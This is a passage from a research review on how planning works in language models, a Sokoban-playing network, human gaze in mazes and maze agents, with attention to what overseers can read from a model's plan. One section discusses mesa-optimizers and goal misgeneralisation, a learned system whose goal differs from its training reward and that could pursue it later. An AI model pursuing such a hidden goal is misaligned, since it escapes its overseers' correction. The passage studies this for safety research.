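Lawsen's other main objection was clearly right: the original experiment included unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, and scored them as failures. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed.

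Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible cases. They point out that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and that the shortest solution for three pairs has 11 moves. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since someone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between alternatives. Both explanations may be true, and either would make a long correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi weak evidence that a model can plan.

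### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The models evidently knew the method, since they could write the program, but they couldn't apply it for hundreds of moves without a mistake. Writing the program doesn't show that they could have worked out the method themselves, because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, the program is a standard textbook example and was almost certainly in their training data.

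Small errors add up quickly over so many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, but only a 36 per cent chance with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It tested models on the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in a random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. As the number of moves requested increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

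However, a constant error rate doesn't fit Shojaee's results. If a model makes its first mistake at around move 50 with eight disks, its error rate is roughly 2 per cent per move. At that rate it would also fail nearly half the five-disk puzzles, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved. Each move must be harder to get right when there are more disks, perhaps because the model has more to keep track of. Choosing words at random is not the main cause of the errors either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with its usual random sampling, but none with sampling turned off.

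If keeping track is the problem, asking for one move at a time should help. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) did this in *LEAD* with OpenAI's o4-mini, giving it the strategy and the current position in a fresh request for each move. On puzzles of up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8 per cent on any step. That is still far too high to get through the 4,095 moves a 12-disk puzzle needs, but the errors were spread fairly evenly over the steps, so asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most of them. They describe an earlier system by Meyerson and colleagues that used such votes to complete a Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without an error.

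The same approach failed on Checkers Jumping. On a few hard steps, o4-mini gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, so taking more votes only made that answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got past these steps by having the model write out the next eight moves instead of one and combining the predictions from neighbouring positions. A short lookahead therefore helped even though the model already had the strategy.

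Newer models do better on the Tower of Hanoi without such help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a set of increasingly large Hanoi problems by itself, and 91 per cent within a system built around a formal planning language. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) still reports sharp drops in accuracy across nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, but no one seems to have published a Hanoi test of them. The limit of about eight disks applies to models from early 2025 and cannot be used to judge what current models can do.

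### Do the models set subgoals?

No study of these puzzles appears to show a language model setting subgoals as people do. Shojaee and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only by extracting complete lists of moves and checking whether each one solved the puzzle. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct list early and then wrote incorrect ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find a correct list only after several failures, and with eight or more disks it never found one. These results show when the model found an answer, but not whether it did so by reasoning that the largest disk had to move first.

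The experiments with prescribed strategies can't settle the question either, because people supplied the subgoals. *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task* compares machines with people on a tower puzzle, but programmers wrote the planners it uses.

For a better test, researchers could mark each point in a trace where the model names an intermediate state, such as "disks 1 to 7 on the middle peg", then change that state and see whether the later moves change too. Rush Hour would be a good puzzle for this, since it usually offers a choice of subgoals and few models can have memorised the solutions. Olieslagers's tree would show which subgoals were available at each move, and researchers could give people the same puzzles.

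Even if a model did state its subgoals, reading them might not have revealed the failures in the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution for eight disks, the largest disk moves once, at move 128. The first 127 moves all serve the subgoal of getting the other seven disks out of its way, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50. A person who read "move seven disks to the middle peg, then the largest to the right" would have found nothing wrong with the plan. Finding the mistake would have required checking the individual moves, which a simple program can do for this puzzle because its rules are known exactly.

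## Sokoban: a network that plans from both ends

Researchers have found a network that reasons back from the goal in Sokoban. It is much smaller than a language model, and researchers have yet to show a language model doing the same in a tower puzzle. In Sokoban, the player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes, one at a time, onto marked target squares. The networks in this section trained on levels with four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares.

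The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. To push a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand where the walls are. Once a box is in a corner that isn't a target, nobody can solve the level. A box against an outer wall can slide along it but never leave it. An overseer would therefore have to spot a bad plan before the player makes the irreversible push.

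### A network without built-in search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained a model-free agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels. The agent earned points for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, and received a small penalty for every move.

The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines that square's numbers with those of its eight neighbours, so information mostly travels one square per update. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for nine updates in total. It then carries its numbers over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan as it moves.

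Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved as a planner should, without looking inside it. A planner should be able to handle unfamiliar levels. After a billion moves of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with a built-in simulator. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. It also learned from fairly few examples. When it trained on 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had practised. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.

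Finally, a planner should benefit from extra time. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, which raised its success on harder levels by about 5 per cent. This result is the hardest to explain if the agent only follows rules of thumb, because nothing on the board changes while it waits. But the result doesn't show what the network does with the extra time.

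### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself inside a network of the same design. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to read two things about each square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second was whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never.

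A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square and had five possible answers, so it had 160 weights, too few to compute a route through the maze by itself. It still did far better than a probe that received the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers helped very little, so the network evidently stores its plan for a square at that square.

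When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, many at the same time, which the researchers compare to parallel bidirectional search. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. In another, the arrows changed which box was going to which target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the arrows became steadily more accurate predictions of what it later did.

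To test whether the plan controls the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity to mark squares on the short route "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. In one set of levels the agent walked the route itself, and in the other it pushed a box along it. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. For comparison, they also changed the network's activity by similar amounts in random directions.

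| Layer altered | Agent walked the long route | Same, random changes | Agent pushed the box the long way | Same, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network computed the rest. This is better evidence of planning than a change in a single move would be, because the network built a new plan around the altered move.

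These levels were simple and made for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, changing one step at a time in difficult standard levels. Changing the direction planned for a box altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For the direction planned for the agent itself, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. Where the agent has to stand to push a box largely determines its steps, so its own planned directions probably matter only while it is walking freely, as it was in Bush's levels.

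The network often ignored a change to its plan that would have pushed a box against a wall the box later had to leave. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better plan and followed that. An overseer who edits such a plan once therefore can't assume that the edit will last.

### How the network draws a route

Probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's weights to find out how, and finds that the plan can be read without a probe. The network stores 32 numbers for each square, one in each of 32 channels, so each channel has one number for every square on the board. In a "box down" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box down from there.

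The three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, hold future moves. Kernels, which are small grids of weights that work the same way at every square, turn one mark on a sheet into another. The small level below shows how. It has the same kind of choice as one of the researchers' examples, but its layout is simpler and its numbers are invented.

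| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | |
| **4** | | | | target |

Walls surround the grid. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Both routes take four pushes.

| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Marks appear beside the box and the target | "down" at b2, "right" at c4 | "right" at b2, "down" at d3 |
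| Kernels extend both ends in a straight line | "down" at b3, "right" at b4 | "right" at c2, "down" at d2 |
| The two ends meet | at b4 | at d2 |

The first marks come directly from the picture of the board. A box on b2 could go down or right, and a box on c4 or d3 would need one more push to reach the target. Then the forward kernels extend the marks near the box. A push down from b2 moves the box to b3, so "down" appears at b3. The backward kernels extend the marks near the target. A push right from b4 moves a box to c4, so "right" appears at b4.

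A push down from b3 lands the box on b4, where "right" is already marked, so the first route is complete. The second route joins up at d2 in the same way. The forward kernel would also put "down" at b4, but the wall below contributes a negative number that cancels it. Other kernels extend a route around a corner, for example from "down" to "right". They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

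The network now has two complete routes, one that pushes the box on b2 down and one that pushes it right. The "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other at that square. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.52 and "right" 0.50, and that each update doubles each strength and then subtracts the other. The strengths become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24, and a fourth update makes "right" negative. The forward kernels carry this negative number along the "right" route, which erases the route.

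In the researchers' example, "down" won because the network's weights slightly favour it. When they cut the connections between the two channels in a similar level, both routes stayed active. The competition therefore does select one route, as the researchers say, at least in levels like these.

The network must then turn the winning route into a series of steps. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" marks one square higher. Other channels pick out the next step from the agent's whole path. Changing these next-step channels changed the agent's action as intended 99.7 per cent of the time. Changing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, somewhat better than the best probes.

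Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this by using separate channels for pushes within about the next ten moves and for pushes between ten and fifty moves away. It stores the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term channel. Only short-term channels compete with each other, so a plan for the near future doesn't erase a later one.

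### Dead ends and unexplained channels

In one larger level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a route grow backward from the target to a square where it could continue upward or turn left. It continued upward because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned right and hit a wall. The wall produced negative numbers, which spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the junction. The left branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box.

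To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones. The bad route survived, and the network's plan led through the wall. They then tried the same change in 512 levels, wherever a mark had faded next to a negative number. The change stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term marks also fade for other reasons, such as losing to a rival route.

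They also tested how much the network depends on path channels by erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier updates and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing this to a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

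The 37 other channels include 21 that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret and describe as not very useful. The small drop supports that description. But the test removed only a channel's memory, and the channel could still be important within a single update, so an overseer could not rule out that something in those 21 channels affects the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their explanation by using it to repair a failure. The network can run on boards larger than those it trained on if researchers replace its final stage, which expects a fixed size. But it fails on long zigzag levels once the board is larger than 15 by 15 squares. The marks along a route fade with distance, so on a long route they disappear before the route connects. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the marks by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. They also found similar channels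 and kernels in four separately trained networks of the same design. Networks of other designs might plan differently, although Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one.

### Walking in circles

The agent needs time to build its routes, but in most versions of the game it cannot wait, and every move lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves.

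The agent tends to start these cycles when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. The researchers measured the plan by its F1 score, which falls if the probe misses arrows or adds false ones. At the start of a cycle, the score averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at the same point in other levels. During cycles, it rose by 0.96 points per move, compared with 0.60 otherwise, and the plan grew by about two squares per move instead of 1.4.

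If cycles provide thinking time, the agent should need fewer of them when it gets that time in another way. Forcing it to stand still for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers made it stand still just as it was about to circle, it then followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of circling, while the total time they spent waiting and circling hardly changed.

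The delay makes sense given the rewards. The agent loses 0.1 points per move and earns 10 for finishing a level, so a four-move cycle makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the cycles are probably accidental, because the plan does not always improve during them.

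Someone watching the screen could easily take the circling for a fault and interrupt the agent, or assume that nothing was happening. The agent also walks in circles after it has made a level impossible, until time runs out. Circling can therefore mean that the agent is preparing its next push or that it has nothing useful left to do. An overseer who could see the arrows would have a better chance of telling which is happening.

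The arrows are also more reliable later in each level. The plan was still forming during the first five moves. With those moves excluded, the box probe correctly predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 moves in advance. In the forgotten chess puzzles, by contrast, Leela's later layers overrode a correct plan before the network moved.

### How people play Sokoban

No published study seems to record people's speech or eye movements while they play Sokoban. The closest comparison is *Human Problem Solving* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2010), which recorded people's moves and times on 35 online levels, each with four boxes, like those the networks trained on. The 294 people who solved at least one level spent a total of 785 hours on the puzzles.

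Almost three quarters of the reachable positions in these levels were dead, meaning that the level was unsolvable from there. Players spent only 14.5 per cent of their time in them. They usually noticed the mistake fairly quickly and started again, which the network can't do.

Players also spent more of their time far from the solution, and tended to finish quickly once they were about halfway there. In many hard levels they lingered just before a bottleneck, a narrow set of positions that every good route passes through. This is a little like the network's circling before its first pushes, since both spend time early on, when a mistake can make the level unsolvable. But people can stand still while they think, and the network had to keep moving, so an observer would not find the pauses that are a natural sign of thought in people.

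The levels looked alike, but their median solving times ranged from one minute to nearly an hour. How easily a player could split a level in two explained the difference better than the length of the shortest solution did, and the number of possible positions did not explain it. To measure how easily a level split, Jarušek and Pelánek divided its four boxes into two pairs and counted the fewest stretches of work that would solve it if each stretch moved boxes from only one pair. In one level, players could finish one pair and then the other, and the median time was about three minutes. Another level needed at least seven stretches, and its median time was almost 54 minutes. Across all the levels, this count had a rank correlation of 0.82 with solving time, compared with 0.47 for the length of the shortest solution.

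People therefore seem to rely on dealing with one part of a level at a time, though solving times can't show what they were thinking, and later work hasn't shown it either. In *What makes people think a puzzle is fun to solve?*, Chu, Zheng and Fan had 250 people play Sokoban, but they studied the players' enjoyment and left their search strategies to future research. In *Problem difficulty and waiting time shape the level of detail*, Eluchans and Pezzulo (2026) recorded eye movements as people planned on a grid with several targets, but the task was not Sokoban.

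Parts of the network's method would still be familiar to most people. It plans in routes and drops those that hit a wall. It also works back from the goal, as people appear to do in Rush Hour. Someone looking at the arrows could follow this without training in neural networks.

The Sokoban network plans the routes of all four boxes at once, on a single map. According to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), cognitive scientists mainly model human planning as search through a decision tree, which examines one position after another. The network doesn't appear to build such a tree. Because its routes grow together, there is no sequence of steps to follow from one move to the next, and often no meaningful answer to the question of which option it considered first.

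The arrows also give little information about order. They show where each box will go but not which box goes first, apart from the rough division between short-term and long-term channels. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues say that they can't yet explain what determines when it switches. This gap matters because having to switch between boxes also makes a level hard for people, so the arrows leave out the most in the levels where an overseer would most need help understanding the plan.

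They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can make the network choose a different route for no apparent reason. Even a person who understood the method perfectly might be unable to predict which of two similar routes it would choose. A useful next step would be to run the network on Jarušek and Pelánek's 35 levels and see whether it circles most or fails on the levels that take people longest.

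### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training is also an optimisation process, and it may produce such a system. The worry is that the system's goal could differ from the one its training rewarded. It might then do well in training but later use the same planning ability to pursue a different goal.

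Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network proves that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They cite its planning process and the strength of the marks on a route, which they consider a learned value function. Targets make the marks stronger, obstacles make them weaker, and the network follows the route with the strongest marks.

They also argue that these values differ from the training reward, which penalizes every move. The strength of a route doesn't depend on its length, and the network usually takes the shortest route only because that one connects first. To show this, they gave the network a head start on two routes, one of 13 moves and one of 7, leaving each two squares short of connecting. The network chose the longer route, but when they left that route three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

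The best objection comes from the same group's 2024 study, in which Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of producing several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They had failed to find a probe that could read the value of a plan. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

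The 2025 results answer part of this objection, since they show two routes existing side by side until one suppresses the other. It is less clear that the network evaluates the routes. A value should indicate how well a plan will turn out, but in the head-start experiment the strengths mostly reflected which route had connected first. The researchers list this among the ways the marks differ from an ordinary value function. Anyone who requires an optimizer to compare the expected results of its options could reasonably say that this network has a good method of finding routes but no objective.

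The evidence for a separate goal is weaker still. In ordinary levels, the first route to connect is usually the shortest, so the network does almost exactly what its training rewarded. The researchers call the difference benign, and the agent still tries to get boxes to targets and differs only in how it does so. They do not show the network pursuing any goal other than solving the level.

A more convincing test would alter the channels that record where the targets are. If researchers moved a target in those channels but not on the board, and new routes grew towards the false location, they would have evidence that the planning process serves a goal that can be altered separately. In a related test, the 2024 study tried to change which target the network would fill next, but this altered the agent's action as intended in under 5 per cent of cases. For now, the experiments give much stronger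 support to the claim that the network learned to plan than to the claim that it has a goal of its own.

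## Mazes and route choices: planning seen through the eyes

A maze is simpler than Sokoban because a plan is just a route. If people's eyes follow the route before they start moving, an observer can see part of the plan without asking them about it.

### Eyes that run ahead

In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had 13 people collect bananas in virtual reality. The five arenas ranged from an almost empty space to a maze where usually only one route connected two places. People could see over the walls. Their joystick stayed locked until they looked at the banana, which vanished a fifth of a second later. They then had to travel to the spot from memory. Each person did this 50 times in each arena.

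When people reached the banana's location or a spot beside it, their route was on average 1.1 times as long as the shortest one. When they missed, they still took a fairly direct route to the wrong place, so they had probably forgotten where the banana was.

Before moving, people spent about two thirds of the time looking at the banana's location. In complex arenas they looked there less and paid more attention to the walls and gaps that affected their route. To measure how much a gap matters, the researchers calculated how much longer the shortest route would be if the person misremembered the gap as a wall. If the route takes 8 steps through the gap and 20 without it, the gap scores 12. Before people moved, the places they looked at scored higher for the real goal than for a randomly chosen one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. While they were still searching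 for the banana, the figure was 52 per cent.

People also swept their eyes along the route they were about to take, more than ten times as fast as they then travelled it. Some sweeps ran forward, and others ran backward from the goal.

| Share of time spent on | Before moving | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Backward sweeps | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Forward sweeps | 5.2% | 10.5% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people do their initial planning mainly by sweeping back from the goal. These figures alone don't show that, because people spent almost the same time on forward and backward sweeps before moving. When the first sweep came before moving, it was more likely to run backward, which is better evidence. Before people moved, backward sweeps were also more common when the route had more turns or initially led away from the goal. This fits the backward reasoning that people seem to use in Rush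 Hour.

Once they were moving, people treated each turn as a subgoal. They kept their eyes on the next turn, glanced at alternative routes shortly before reaching it, and often swept their gaze ahead to the one after it while turning.

An overseer would find the sweeps harder to use than this suggests. The researchers detected them by comparing each person's gaze with the route they later took, which someone watching live wouldn't know. Sweeps also filled only about a tenth of the time before people started moving. They were more common in complex arenas, where a prediction would be most useful, but the researchers did not test whether an observer could predict the route from gaze alone.

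### Planning while looking

Lakshminarasimhan, Zhu and Angelaki (2023), in *Planning By Active Sensing*, used the same recordings to design a planning algorithm. It knows where the goal is but not where the walls are, so it starts by giving every possible step a probability of 0.5 of being open. It then looks at the starting point and corrects its map nearby:

new probability = old probability + W × (truth − old probability).

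The true value is 1 for an open step and 0 for a blocked one. W is 1 where the algorithm is looking and shrinks with distance. Where W is 0.8, the estimated probability that a step is open rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the step is open and falls to 0.1 if it is blocked. The algorithm then updates its estimate of how good its current position is and looks at the neighbouring position that now seems best. It repeats this until its gaze reaches the goal. If it finds an unexpected wall, the positions leading there lose value and its gaze takes a detour.

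The algorithm typically needed 16 looks to find a route, compared with 57 for a version that looked at random places. The number of looks grew with the length of the route but otherwise hardly depended on the size of the maze. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm could end up following a long, winding route that starts in a promising direction. It also looks only forward from the start, so it leaves out people's backward sweeps. The algorithm provides good evidence that looking along a possible route is an efficient way to plan, but weaker evidence that people plan by these particular steps.

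### Which future state comes next

In a maze, people can use peripheral vision to see several places at once. Callaway and colleagues designed their task to prevent this. Their 28 participants saw eleven circles, each worth between −8 and 8 points, connected by arrows, and had 15 seconds to choose and follow a path. A circle's points appeared only while the participant was looking at it. The circles were in random order around a ring, so two that were side by side on the screen could be far apart on the path.

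After looking at a circle, people looked next at a circle one arrow ahead 38 per cent of the time, at the alternative from the same fork 17 per cent of the time, and back at the preceding circle 12 per cent of the time. Monte Carlo tree search would not produce this order, because each of its simulations runs forward from the start without switching between the options at a fork. Best-first search, which van Opheusden's model of four-in-a-row players uses, does compare those options. But it doesn't need to return to a circle it has already examined, and Callaway and colleagues found that 41 per cent of looks were returns. People seemed to combine the two methods.

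The more often people had looked at a circle, the more likely they were to move to it, whatever it was worth, although the size of this effect is uncertain. This is puzzling, because if people were looking back to check how many points a circle was worth, repeated looks at a bad one should have put them off it. The researchers tentatively suggest that people couldn't remember the whole tree and were using the circles to find their way around it. An observer might therefore take repeated looks as a hint about where someone will go, but not as a sign that they like what they found there.

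The task also tested the influential idea that people stop exploring a path as soon as they see a large loss. This tendency was weak. People became slightly more likely to continue as the last circle's points increased, with no special drop for large losses. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may develop a habit of avoiding losses when the losses stay in the same place, whereas in this task their locations changed every time. People also did not search to a fixed depth, but became less likely to continue the further ahead they looked.

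Gaze also helped to explain people's mistakes. People gave later points too little weight mostly because they had not looked that far ahead, rather than because they cared less about the future. Overall, their choices gave later points only 57 per cent as much weight as immediate ones. When the researchers counted only the points a person had looked at, the figure rose to 94 per cent. Someone watching their eyes could have known which points they were missing before they moved.

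### A maze with pieces left out

People can look at an obstacle and still leave it out of their plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people plan over a simplified maze containing only the obstacles that matter. In their model, the value of keeping a set of obstacles in mind is

value = −(steps the resulting plan takes in the real maze) − (number of obstacles in the set).

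Suppose the obvious route to the goal takes 10 steps, but obstacle X blocks it near the end. Another route takes 12 steps, and obstacle Y is far from both routes.

| Obstacles kept in mind | Result in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only Y | The plan takes the obvious route and gets stuck at X | Very low |
| Only X | The plan takes the other route | −12 − 1 = −13 |
| X and Y | The plan takes the other route | −12 − 2 = −14 |

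It is best to remember only X, even though the chosen route never goes near it.

To test the model, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model kept. Because these ratings depend on people's judgement of their own attention, the researchers also gave 78 people a memory test, using mazes designed to include obstacles like X. The obstacles disappeared once the person started moving, and afterwards the person was shown two possible obstacles and chose which one had been there. The model predicted which obstacles people would remember.

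People might remember an obstacle because it is conspicuous or because they walked past it. To check this, the researchers had one control group look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning a route, and another follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered.

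In another experiment, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover obstacles that were useful according to the model, and they hovered over those for longer.

The model describes which obstacles people keep in mind, but it is an unlikely account of how they choose them. It makes a plan for every possible set of obstacles, so seven obstacles require 128 plans. Planning once with all seven would be easier. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people start with almost no obstacles in mind and imagine moving towards the goal. At each step they look just ahead, add any obstacle in the way, and gradually forget those they have passed.

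The new model fitted the mouse data much better, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, against 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's model. But people in those experiments had to uncover obstacles step by step before they could know which ones mattered. In the memory test, where people saw the whole maze while they planned, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.93. The mouse data are therefore weak evidence about how people simplify a maze that they can see.

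The two models have different implications for an overseer. If Chen and colleagues are right, a person who happens to try the open route first may never notice X, but would take the same route as someone who had noticed it. An overseer could wrongly assume that both knew the other way was blocked. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on Ho's model to infer from people's behaviour what they had paid attention to. That can work only when ignoring something changes what people do.

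### Networks that have to move their gaze

A network that receives a whole maze as a picture does not need to look around. *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task* (Li, Watters and colleagues, 2022) made looking around useful by letting the networks choose where to look next and making the picture clear only near that point. The signal from a point d pixels away was multiplied by e^(−d/5), so it kept 37 per cent of its strength at 5 pixels and 5 per cent at 15 pixels. The maze was 39 pixels wide, and added noise hid the faintest parts.

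Each maze had a single path without branches, and the task was to find where it came out. The researchers did not train the networks to copy human eye movements. They trained three networks of the same design with different objectives, then compared their gaze with that of 14 people:

- The exit network learned to get its gaze to the exit as quickly as possible.
- The simulation network learned to predict the position of an imaginary ball rolling along the path at a steady speed. Its objective said nothing about where to look.
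- The hybrid network learned to do both.

| Compared with a person's gaze | Average distance between nearest points | Area between the gaze paths |
|---|---|---|
| Exit network | 0.987 | 1.135 |
| Hybrid network | 0.848 | 0.811 |
| Simulation network | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| Another person | 0.762 | 0.750 |

Lower numbers mean greater similarity. The simulation network matched people even more closely than they matched one another, which is possible because its gaze varied less than theirs. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people solve the maze by imagining something moving through it.

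The comparison slightly favours the simulation network, because the researchers set the ball's speed using the average length of path that people covered per eye movement. That network also followed the path more closely than people, who tended to cut corners. The path never branched, so nobody had to choose a route, and the results only cover how people follow a path, which is one part of planning one.

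They also suggest that limiting an agent's vision isn't enough to make its gaze informative. The exit network had the same narrow view as the simulation network, but it often made large jumps across the maze, so an overseer would have learned much less about the path from watching where it looked.

### A goal that researchers can move

The Sokoban experiments left open whether researchers could move a goal inside a network and have the agent pursue it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had already done something like this with an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. No one could have told these two goals apart in the training mazes, because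 both led to almost the same place.

In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and another destination, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances in each maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for walking distance, so the agent was apparently drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the route to it was long.

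About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high numbers at the cheese's position. The researchers replaced their contents with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers then raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

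Their control was only partial. They measured it by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to the chosen place. In small mazes this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, an agent would deviate from a ten-step route more than 97 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either change, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

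There is no such evidence of a separate goal for the Sokoban network. But Mini and colleagues studied the maze agent's goals and don't show that it plans a route. It could choose a direction at each fork without working out the rest of the way. Researchers have therefore found a plan in the Sokoban network and a movable goal in the maze network, and a mesa-optimizer of the worrying kind would need both.

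### Larger mazes and a method that stops working

Some networks solve a maze by running the same layers repeatedly. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reports that such networks, trained on small mazes, solved about half of a set of larger ones, and more when they ran for longer. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a later network, DT-Net. It had trained only on mazes nine squares wide, counting the walls, but with 3,000 repetitions it solved every test maze up to 99 squares wide.

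DT-Net does not appear to have learned a general way to solve mazes. Its training mazes had no loops and all started at a dead end. With other starting points, its accuracy on nine-square mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent. It also often failed on mazes with loops, and running it for longer didn't help.

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops hinted at its method. It left the loops in its answer, as does a procedure called dead-end filling. This procedure fills in any open square that has only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the goal, and repeats this until no dead ends are left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure never removes it. On 143,000 mazes, DT-Net's answer matched the result of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including when both were wrong.

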